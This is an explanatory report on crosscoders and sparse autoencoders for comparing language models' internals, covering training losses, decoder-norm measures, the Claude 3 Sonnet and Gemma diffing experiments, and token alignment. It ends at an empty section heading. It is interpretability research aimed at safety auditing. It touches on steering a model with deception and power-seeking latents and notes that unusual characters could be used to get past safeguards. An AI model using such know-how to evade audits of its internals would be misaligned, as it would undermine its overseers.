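# Crosscoders and joint dictionaries for matching features between different language models

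## Features, sparse dictionaries and why two models are hard to compare

A crosscoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of two or more language models at once, so that a single list of learned components describes all of them. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by the computations inside it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, October 2024), a research note from Anthropic, introduced the method. Its main use is model diffing, which means finding the differences between two models' internals. Programmers review a new version of a program by reading the changes, and researchers hope that safety auditors could do the same with a new model.

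The two models being compared are often a base model and a finetuned version of it. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. Finetuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers questions and declines dangerous requests. Because finetuning starts from the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the two models remain closely related. Models of different sizes, or from different companies, don't have this shared starting point.

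### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers by adding to them. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. The length of the list, called the model's width, is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and 3,584 for the larger Gemma-2-9B. Geometrically, an activation is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

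The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning, so most interpretability work assumes that directions carry the meaning instead. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a speaker lying. When the property is present, the activation has a larger component along the corresponding direction.

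A second assumption, superposition, explains how a model could hold more features than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions can contain only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can contain vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are present at once, the model can use these nearly perpendicular directions with only a little interference. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) builds on both assumptions, which remain hypotheses. Some known structures do not reduce to single directions. For instance, several models arrange the months of the year in a circle.

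### Sparse autoencoders

When a model represents more features than its activation space has axes, we can't identify the features by inspecting individual axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find the features from data by reconstructing one model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. This report calls each entry a latent and reserves "feature" for something the model itself represents. Whether a given latent captures a given feature has to be tested empirically.

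An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes one number $f_i(x)$ for each latent $i$. If the number is zero the latent is silent; if it is positive the latent "fires", with that strength. The decoder stores one direction $d_i$ per latent, its decoder vector, and adds up the directions of the latents that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

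$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, multiplies each latent's strength $f_i$ by the length of its decoder vector $d_i$, which favors reconstructing each activation with few latents. Without the length factor, training could lower the penalty by making $f_i$ small and $d_i$ long. The constant $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. A newer family of SAEs replaces the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each token.

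Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the latents never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens.

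Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so a language model usually does it. It reads passages on which a latent fires and proposes a label. A second model uses the label to predict where the latent will fire on other text, and the accuracy of those predictions is the label's score. Steering tests what the latent does. The experimenter adds a multiple of the decoder vector to the model's activations while it generates text and watches how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with latents that included ones for deception and power-seeking, and the output changed in ways that fitted the labels. Randomly drawn latents do much worse. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) steered Pythia-70M, a very small research model, with 300 latents from an ordinary SAE, and a judge model rated the text as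 moving towards the labelled concept in 6.3 percent of trials.

### Why raw activations cannot settle the comparison

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a large model represents deception more than a small one does. The auditor trains an SAE on each, finds a latent labelled "deception" in both, and counts. In the small model the latent fires on 2 tokens in 10,000 and in the large model on 6. The tempting conclusion is that the large model represents deception three times as often. But the small model's latent may respond to the word "lie" and its synonyms, and the large model's to stories in which somebody conceals a plan. In that case the ratio of 3 compares two different things. The numbers are comparable only if both latents measure the same feature. (Even then they would not show that either model deceives anyone: Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable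 of lying and actually lying are different things.)

Comparing directions cannot show whether two latents match if their models have different widths, because the angle between a vector in 2,304 dimensions and one in 3,584 is undefined.

Two models of equal width are still hard to compare, because the coordinates of an independently trained model are close to arbitrary. Suppose a layer multiplies each incoming activation $x$, written as a row, by a weight matrix $W$. If we rotate every activation by a matrix $R$ and replace $W$ with $R^{\top}W$, the layer still computes $(xR)(R^{\top}W) = xW$. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves the general version: with matching changes to the weights, a rotation of the hidden states leaves a transformer's outputs identical on every input. Training on text therefore gives no reason to prefer one rotation over another. In practice, some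 axes within a model do become unusual, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), following earlier work, attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm. But this does not make axis 17 of one model correspond to axis 17 of another.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the effect on nine copies of Pythia-70M trained with different random seeds, which fix a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The rotation between any two copies was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant average would have. After McCann fitted a single rotation on one batch of activations, the same SAE came within 0.025 of the explained variance it reached on its own model. However, 98 percent of latents had a counterpart in the other copy's SAE with a fairly similar decoder direction,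 which is hard to reconcile with the other results because random rotations should have ruled it out. This similarity still did not make the dictionary usable on the other model without the fitted rotation.

A finetuned model is easy to compare with its base model because it inherits the base model's coordinates. To compare other pairs of models, a researcher needs either a map between the two models' spaces (training a linear map is called stitching) or a method that does not depend on coordinates.

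### Similarity scores for whole representations

Coordinate-free comparison is the older idea. Researchers run the same sentences, say a thousand, through both models and work out which sentences lie close together in each. They can then compare the two patterns of closeness even if the models differ in width. Rotation does not affect the comparison because it does not change distances. Lindsey and colleagues trace the approach to a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell. Later measures include SVCCA, which finds the most strongly correlated linear combinations of the two representations, and CKA, which compares their main directions of variation.

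The best-known reason to expect common features also comes from this line of work. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when one learns from text and another from images. For each captioned picture, they found the 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model, then computed the overlap. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. They chose this measure because it is less strict than CKA, which had shown only a very weak trend.

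Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this evidence shows much less than its readers assumed. The original test used 1,024 image-caption pairs. In so small a collection, an item's nearest neighbours are often not very similar to it, and two models can pick the same ones simply because the collection contains nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It held steady only when they increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the collection, as one would expect if the models shared broad categories but little fine structure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct the scores for chance and conclude that vision and language models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Koepke and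 colleagues point out, however, that the number of neighbours in this test also falls in the range that measures coarse structure.

The dispute is about how well language models match image models; language models agree strongly with one another. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models order captions within a single category of picture, a fine-grained test, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across model families. So it is reasonable to expect language models to have many features in common. But an auditor can't tell from these scores which features are shared. Even if two models' whole representations correlate at 0.95, deception may not belong to the part that agrees.

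### Matching latents after training

A finer method is to train one SAE per model and then pair latents across models by their firing patterns, since decoder vectors from different models are not comparable. Two latents that fire on the same tokens of the same text probably respond to the same thing.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, matched latents between two models of similar size but different design: Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which processes text through a running state and has no attention mechanism. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents at every layer of both models and recorded every latent's activations over 1 million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they took the highest correlation with any Mamba latent. These correlations averaged 0.74, and just over 30 percent exceeded 0.95. The pairs above 0.95 were mostly simple latents that fire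 on a single token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. Latents with more complex meanings typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and the two latents in a pair often fired on the same theme but at different strengths.

Wang and colleagues conclude that most features are similar in the two models, and their control experiments support them. A second Pythia with a different seed scored 0.76 against the first, barely above Mamba's 0.74. A more informative control compared two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia, which scored only 0.81. Most of the gap between Mamba's score and a perfect 1 therefore arises without any difference between models.

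Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether matched latents also have the same geometric relations to one another in each model. They paired latents by correlation, then removed latents that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and many-to-one matches. This filtering typically kept about 20 percent of pairs, with a range of 10 to 30 percent, though it kept 7 percent in a comparison of two Llama models. The remaining pairs had similar geometry. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter measure, which correlates the distances between latents, gave a much lower score of 0.195, still far above chance.

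The 20 percent is how much of a dictionary remains after filtering for clean one-to-one pairs. It is not an estimate of how many features two models share, because some of the filters discard pairs that may be good. The method has two other limits that matter for safety work. First, it needs models that cut text into the same tokens, which rules out most pairs from different companies. Second, Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A latent that fires on 2 tokens in 10,000, like the one in the auditor's example, would fire four or five times in that sample, too few for a trustworthy correlation.

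### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated a cause of the low ceiling in Wang and colleagues' control. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in the first SAE with a unique latent in the second, maximizing average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. Directions within one model are comparable, so cosine similarity can measure the angle between them, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if both assignments gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

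By that standard the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Not all of these latents were noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its behaviour well, but the latent it was matched to in the other SAE was unrelated.

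This is a serious problem for comparing models. Applying the same procedure to a model and an exact copy of it would leave 58 percent of the latents unmatched, and a careless reader would mistake them for differences between the models.

How unstable the features are depends on how the SAEs are trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average, under a looser criterion that ignores the encoder. Latents that almost never reappeared tended to fire rarely and on surface patterns such as word fragments, and deleting them hardly affected the reconstruction. Together, though, these latents covered much the same region of activation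 space in every run, with each SAE dividing it up differently.

A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on little data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 percent of latents matched it strictly. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Jedryszek and Crook raised the overlap between seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent by penalising large weights, but about 90 percent of the latents died. They suspect that much of the gain came from the smaller dictionary.

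Two models are hard to compare partly because "the same feature" can mean more than one thing. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparing latents by direction and by firing pattern can give completely different answers, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents might add the same direction but never fire together, because one fires in French text and the other in English, while two that always fire together might add perpendicular directions. Dictionaries also divide features differently. If one SAE has a single latent where another has three, a one-to-one matching will count two of the three as missing. Directions can't be compared directly between models of different width, so a claim that two latents are the same rests on when they fire or on what they do to the output.

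A joint dictionary is trained on the activations of several models together, so each latent has a counterpart in every model from the start and no matching is needed afterwards. A crosscoder encodes all the models' activations into one common code. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a different kind of joint dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters each, from different families. Its latents correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched after training. Some of that advantage comes from the training objective, which rewards a code from one model for reconstructing the activations of the others.

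## How a crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns from pairs of activations. The researcher runs the same passage through model A, usually a base model, and model B, usually its finetuned version, and records one activation from each at every token, normally from the same layer. Each pair $(x^A, x^B)$ is one training example. Published runs on open models use between 100 and 400 million pairs.

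The raw pairs often need rescaling. If B's activations are on average twice as long as A's, B's errors will dominate the training and B's decoder vectors will come out longer, regardless of what the two models represent. In the code repository *crosscoder model diff replication*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) multiply each model's activations by a constant chosen so that their average length equals the square root of the model's width. For Gemma-2-2B, that length is 48.

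### One code, two reconstructions

For each latent $i$, the encoder reads both activations and produces a single number:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^A \cdot x^A + e_i^B \cdot x^B + c_i\right)$$

The encoder vector $e_i^A$ holds one weight for each number in A's activation, and $e_i^B$ does the same for B. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so $e_i^A \cdot x^A$ is large when A's activation points along $e_i^A$. The offset $c_i$ sets how large the sum of the two dot products must be for the latent to fire, and ReLU turns any negative total into zero.

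Suppose that on some token A's activation contributes 1.5, B's contributes 0.8 and the offset is −0.3. The latent fires with strength 2.0. On another token A might again contribute 1.5 while B contributes −1.6. The total is then −0.4 and the latent is silent, for both models. It has no separate strength for A and for B. (Some implementations average the two contributions instead of adding them, among them those of Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, and Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*. This makes little difference, since training can simply double the encoder weights.)

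The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the common code, using a separate set of directions for each model:

$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

Here $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the latent's two decoder vectors, and $b^A$ and $b^B$ are constant offsets. A latent that fires with strength 2.0 adds $2d_i^A$ to the reconstruction of A and $2d_i^B$ to the reconstruction of B. The two vectors can point in unrelated directions and can have different numbers of entries, so the equations work for models of different widths. They extend to more than two models, and Lindsey and colleagues tried three models of different sizes in their original note.

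When the two widths are equal, we can also picture a crosscoder as an SAE trained on a single long list, made by joining A's activation and B's activation end to end. For two versions of Gemma-2-2B, this list has 4,608 entries. The SAE encodes and reconstructs the activations exactly as a crosscoder does. Only the sparsity penalty differs, and this difference matters a good deal.

Lindsey and colleagues originally wanted to follow features through the layers of one model, and their general equations index layers where the equations above index models. They trained a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss because a single latent could serve many layers, though at large budgets it needed about twice the computing power to match the SAEs' loss. The decoder directions of most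 latents changed substantially from layer to layer. An earlier method had treated a feature as the same in two layers only if it kept the same direction. A crosscoder lets the direction differ between layers and treats features as the same if they fire on the same data.

A crosscoder identifies features by the tokens they fire on, but it uses a single code for both models, so each latent necessarily fires on the same tokens in both. Co-firing inside a crosscoder is therefore no evidence that both models represent the feature. Designs with one encoder per model can check this, because each model produces its own code. A crosscoder can reveal differences between the models only through its decoder vectors or through what it fails to reconstruct.

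### Why the penalty adds the decoder lengths

Training makes the following quantity small, on average over the pairs:

$$\|x^A-\hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B-\hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The third is the SAE's L1 penalty, with $\lambda$ as before, except that it multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of its two decoder lengths.

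Adding the lengths is a choice. An SAE trained on the long list of 4,608 numbers would treat the latent's two decoder vectors as one long vector and use its length, $\sqrt{\|d_i^A\|^2 + \|d_i^B\|^2}$. To see what hangs on this, take a feature that both models represent, and suppose each model needs a decoder vector of length 1 to reconstruct it. The crosscoder can use one shared latent with length 1 in both models. Or it can use two exclusive latents that fire together, one with lengths 1 and 0, the other with lengths 0 and 1. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well. At strength 1, and leaving out the factor $\lambda$, the penalties are:

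| Solution | Sum of lengths | Root of squares |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 + 1 = 2 | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 |
| Two exclusive latents | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If the penalty combines the norms of the two vectors as the square root of the sum of their squares, it is about 30 percent lower when the crosscoder merges the vectors into one latent than when it keeps them apart. Adding the norms instead gives the same penalty either way.

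The sum also pushes latents that are almost exclusive to one model towards being fully exclusive. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B. If training shortens B's vector by 0.01, the sum falls by 0.01. The root of squares falls by only about 0.001, and this reduction approaches zero as B's vector gets shorter. A short decoder vector therefore tends to stay short but nonzero under the root of squares. Under the sum, the pressure to shrink stays constant, so the vector shrinks to zero unless it reduces B's reconstruction error by enough to offset the penalty.

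This is how an L1 crosscoder comes to have latents whose decoder vector has almost zero length in one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, describes adding the lengths as a key design choice because it encourages exclusive latents, which taking one length over both models (the root of the summed squares) does not produce. Lindsey and colleagues wanted such latents, and also a loss that they could compare directly with the combined loss of separate SAEs. They concede that taking one length over both models gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of latents that fire, and suggest it for work in which neither of those aims matters.

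The constant pressure can also erase a decoder vector that the model uses only weakly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this flaw and a related one in L1 crosscoders, and they recommend a different sparsity rule in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

### BatchTopK: a budget instead of a penalty

That rule is BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had proposed for ordinary SAEs. It drops the penalty and limits how many latents may fire. In the version of Minder and colleagues, the crosscoder first computes $f_i$ as before and gives every latent on every token a score:

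$$v_i = f_i \left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

The score has the same form as a latent's share of the L1 penalty, but here the crosscoder uses it only to rank activations. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ activations with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With 1,000 tokens, 73,728 latents and $k = 100$, for example, it keeps 100,000 of almost 74 million activations. The limit applies to the whole batch, so a simple token may use 60 latents and a complicated one 150.

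The score includes the decoder lengths for the same reason the penalty does. Without them, training could raise a latent's rank just by making $f_i$ larger and its decoder vectors shorter.

The remaining loss is the two models' reconstruction error plus a small repair term. Latents that never rank among the top activations get no training signal and would stay dead. The repair term trains a group of these dead latents, typically 512, to reconstruct what the active ones missed, and adds their error to the loss with a weight of about 1/32.

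Ranking within a batch is awkward after training because a token's code would depend on which other tokens were processed with it. Minder and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold $\theta$, which they set by averaging the lowest surviving score in each training batch over many batches. A latent then fires on a token if its score exceeds $\theta$, which keeps the average number of active latents close to $k$.

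When both models represent a feature, the crosscoder can learn either one shared latent or two exclusive latents that fire together. The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions. BatchTopK favors the shared latent because it limits the number of active latents, and the shared latent counts once while the exclusive pair counts twice. BatchTopK also doesn't penalize the length of decoder vectors, so a short vector in one model can remain if it improves reconstruction at all.

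Minder and colleagues tried two other ways of allocating the budget. Scoring latents by the root of squares did not improve the results. Ranking the latents separately for each model, so that each had its own budget, produced more latents that looked exclusive to the finetuned model, but the number that passed their tests for being specific to that model did not increase.

BatchTopK also fits the activations somewhat better. On the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, with about 100 latents active per token, it explained 87.6 percent of the variance in text held back from training, against roughly 84 percent for the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues call the initial length of the decoder vectors crucial for convergence. They set it to 0.05 for the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for BatchTopK. On Llama 3.1 8B, they had to lower BatchTopK's initial length to 0.3 and start with $k = 1{,}000$,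 reducing it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps.

### The relative decoder norm

After training, researchers usually use the relative decoder norm to tell which latents are shared by both models and which belong to only one. It compares the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors for models A and B. The value is near 0 if the latent adds almost nothing to B's reconstruction, near 1 if it adds almost nothing to A's, and 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long.

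Two formulas are in circulation. The sum formula divides B's length by the total:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

The maximum formula divides the difference between the lengths by the longer one, then shifts and halves the result so that it also runs from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^B\| - \|d_i^A\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^A\|, \|d_i^B\|\right)}\right)$$

The two formulas agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1. For a latent with length 4 in B and 1 in A, the sum formula gives 4/5 = 0.8 and the maximum formula gives ½(1 + ¾) = 0.875. Readers can't tell from the citation which formula a paper uses, because Kassem and colleagues credit the sum formula to Lindsey and colleagues' note, while Minder and colleagues credit the maximum formula to the same note. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also uses the maximum formula to compare a small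 ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts.

The cut-offs differ as well. A fair comparison has to translate them into the ratio between the shorter decoder vector and the longer one:

| Label | Source | Formula | Cut-off | Shorter vector as a share of the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Sum | Below 0.05 or above 0.95 | Less than 1/19 |
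| Exclusive | Minder and colleagues | Maximum | Up to 0.1, or 0.9 and above | At most 1/5 |
| Shared | Kissane and colleagues | Sum | 0.3 to 0.7 | More than 3/7 |
| Shared | Minder and colleagues | Maximum | 0.4 to 0.6 | At least 4/5 |

A latent with lengths 6 and 1 is exclusive by Minder and colleagues' standard but falls well short of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues'. A latent with lengths 2 and 1 is shared by Kissane and colleagues' standard, but Minder and colleagues give it no label because their bands leave gaps. About a fifth of the latents in their L1 crosscoder fall into those gaps. None of the cut-offs is based on a theory of how large a contribution must be to count. Lindsey and colleagues used the band from 0.3 to 0.7 to compare activations before and after one component of a single model, and they called the band arbitrary.

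Some researchers take the most extreme latents instead of using a cut-off. Kassem and colleagues examine the three latents that lean furthest towards the finetuned model. Jiralerspong and Bricken, comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, took the 500 most extreme latents on each side of a BatchTopK crosscoder. However, a ranking selects latents even if none are exclusive, and these were only moderately so. On Llama's side, the average relative decoder norm was 0.89, which corresponds to a Qwen vector about an eighth as long as Llama's. On Qwen's side, the Llama vector was typically about a fifth as long as Qwen's. The average latent on either list would not count as exclusive by the 0.95 standard. Jiralerspong and Bricken remark that a standard crosscoder practically never sets a decoder vector to exactly zero.

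The sparsity rule can matter even more than the cut-off. Minder and colleagues applied the same formula and bands to both of their Gemma crosscoders and counted 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model with the L1 penalty and 134 with BatchTopK.

A difference in scale between the models also shifts the relative decoder norm. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, the shared latents center slightly away from 0.5, towards the chat model, whose activations have larger norms. The researchers interpret this as the chat model amplifying what it shares with the base model. Kissane and colleagues' rescaling would remove such an overall difference before training. Either treatment is reasonable, but a relative decoder norm of 0.6 means something slightly different under each.

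### The first experiment: Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues published the first model diff of this kind in October 2024. They trained an L1 crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. If the method worked, latents exclusive to Claude would point to what the model had learned in finetuning, and latents exclusive to the base model would point to what had been lost.

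The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, together about 1 percent of the dictionary. This is roughly what we would expect if finetuning makes a small set of changes to a model that otherwise stays the same, and an auditor can examine that many latents far more easily than a million. However, the clear separation between the groups is limited evidence about the models. A penalty that pushes short decoder vectors all the way to zero tends to remove values between "mostly one model's" and "only one model's", whether or not the models themselves have such a gap.

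Lindsey and colleagues say that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. They describe some striking ones, including several exclusive to the base model that responded to conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind that Claude's training discourages, but they say they cherry-picked these examples. They often found clear latents when they started from a token that interested them and looked at which latents fired on it. Starting from a token is a limitation for an auditor, because choosing the right one requires some idea of what has changed. Model diffing is attractive because it might reveal changes nobody thought to look for.

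The shared latents gave a cleaner result. Because these two models share coordinates, the directions of a latent's two decoder vectors can be compared. For almost all shared latents, the two vectors point the same way, which suggests that the latent stands for the same thing in both models. For a few thousand, however, the correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the finetuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate. This group deserves attention because it is similar in size to the exclusive groups. The relative decoder norm can't pick these latents out because it compares lengths and ignores directions, so an audit that looked only at exclusive latents would miss them all.

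The note also discusses a way to compare the two models that takes less compute. Earlier work had found that an SAE trained on a base model often works well on the finetuned version, so a researcher can run the same SAE on both and see which latents fire in only one of them. This shows old concepts appearing in new places, whereas the crosscoder looks for concepts that only one model has. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that the crosscoder would work better when finetuning takes up a larger share of the total training compute, but left the question open. They presented the experiment as preliminary, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting.

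### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Nobody outside Anthropic could check the Claude result, because the weights are not public. The same month, Kissane and colleagues released code for the same experiment on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents and used the L1 penalty. They trained it on 400 million tokens of general text and chat logs. On average, 81 latents fired per token, and the crosscoder explained about 78 percent of the variance in each model's activations.

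The three groups appeared again, and the great majority of shared latents again had decoder vectors that pointed the same way in both models, though a few had cosine similarities near or below zero. Training must have produced this alignment, because Kissane and colleagues' code starts every latent with two independent random directions, one for each model, and two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Minder and colleagues later reported that 90 percent of the shared latents in their own L1 crosscoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9, but they had started each latent with the same vector for both models.

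The replication did not reproduce the balance between the two models seen in the Claude result. Minder and colleagues recounted the replication's latents with their own formula and bands and found 265 exclusive to the chat model, 98 exclusive to the base model, 14,652 shared and 1,369 in between. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared Anthropic's models, they consistently found nearly equal numbers exclusive to each model. They also ran simulations with artificial features, where they knew how many were exclusive to each model, and the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions. They concluded that the balance probably comes from their models or training setup, not from the method.

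The number of exclusive latents depends heavily on the setup, even for the same two models. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the same Gemma models and layer as the replication, but 4.3 percent of its latents were labelled exclusive to the chat model, compared with 1.6 percent in the replication. Its dictionary was 4.5 times as large, but Minder and colleagues suggest that the format of the training text also contributed. They used conversations in Gemma's chat format, which has special markers between the user's turn and the model's, while the replication left these markers out. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40 percent of the latents exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on such markers, and a crosscoder trained without the markers cannot learn those latents.

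## Lining up tokens, layers and sizes

The Claude and Gemma experiments both compared a model with its finetuned version. The two versions split text into the same tokens and have the same layers, so their activations are already paired. For example, the activation for the 57th token at the middle layer of one pairs with the activation for the 57th token at the middle layer of the other. Llama and Qwen models have no such correspondence, so researchers have to construct one before they can train a joint dictionary on them. If the pairing matches one model's activation for "river" with the other's activation for "bank", no single latent describes both well. The crosscoder may then learn exclusive latents for features that the models share, and researchers could mistake these for real differences between the models.

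### Matching tokens by the text they spell

Suppose two models tokenize the phrase "her unhappiness in 1989". Model A splits it into five tokens (*her, un, happiness, in, 1989*) and model B into six (*her, unhapp, iness, in, 198, 9*). The third token is *happiness* in A but *iness* in B.

Jiralerspong and Bricken match tokens between the two models with an algorithm that compares the tokens' text. It keeps a pointer in each sequence, skips tokens without content (such as bare spaces), and compares the text at the two pointers. If the texts agree, it records one activation from each model and advances both pointers. If they differ, it extends the shorter text with the next token from that sequence until the two texts match, then records the activation at the last token of each span.

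| Step | A's window | B's window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | her | her | Match: record both |
| 2 | un | unhapp | A is shorter: extend A |
| 3 | un + happiness | unhapp | B is shorter: extend B |
| 4 | un + happiness | unhapp + iness | Match: record at "happiness" and "iness" |
| 5 | in | in | Match: record both |
| 6 | 1989 | 198 | B is shorter: extend B |
| 7 | 1989 | 198 + 9 | Match: record at "1989" and "9" |

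The five tokens from one model and six from the other become four pairs, and the activations at "un", "unhapp" and "198" are left out of the training data. The algorithm uses the last token in each window because these models process text from left to right. At "198", model B hasn't processed the 9 that follows. At the end of the window, both models have processed the same text and have to predict the same continuation. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the activation there also summarizes the whole window.

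Of 1,000 sample texts, the algorithm fully aligned 992 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek had trained further. When it fails, it keeps the pairs it has already found and leaves the rest of the text unaligned. Of the 17 failures, 14 were chat texts, and most contained curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the features in the unaligned text will also occur in text that does align. That is plausible for most features, but less so for one that fires mainly on unusual characters, which someone trying to get around a model's safeguards might well use.

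Ognev and colleagues extended the algorithm to four models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. It repeatedly extends the window with the shortest text until all four windows contain the same text, ignoring case and spacing. If a window grows past 16 tokens, the algorithm drops the rest of that stretch of text. On English web pages, 93 percent of 4 million windows matched at the first attempt, with one token per model, and between 91 and 93 percent of each model's tokens ended up as usable positions.

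Only 9 of 11,505 stretches of text failed. Two contained 17-digit runs from document identifiers, which can't fit into a 16-token window because Qwen3 and Gemma-3 give every digit its own token. The other seven contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, whose characters some tokenizers split into separate bytes, and a partial character doesn't match anything in the other models until its last byte arrives. These rates are therefore good evidence for English prose but weak evidence for scripts that tokenizers handle badly.

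The alignment also skips special tokens. These usually include the chat markers that many of Minder and colleagues' chat-exclusive latents fired on. A crosscoder trained on aligned text can detect such features only if they also fire on neighbouring words.

Ognev and colleagues store where each window falls in the source text so that they can add models later. The new model processes the same text, and the algorithm fits its tokens to the existing windows, leaving out any windows it can't cover. The older models' data don't change.

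### When one model's activations are a thousand times longer

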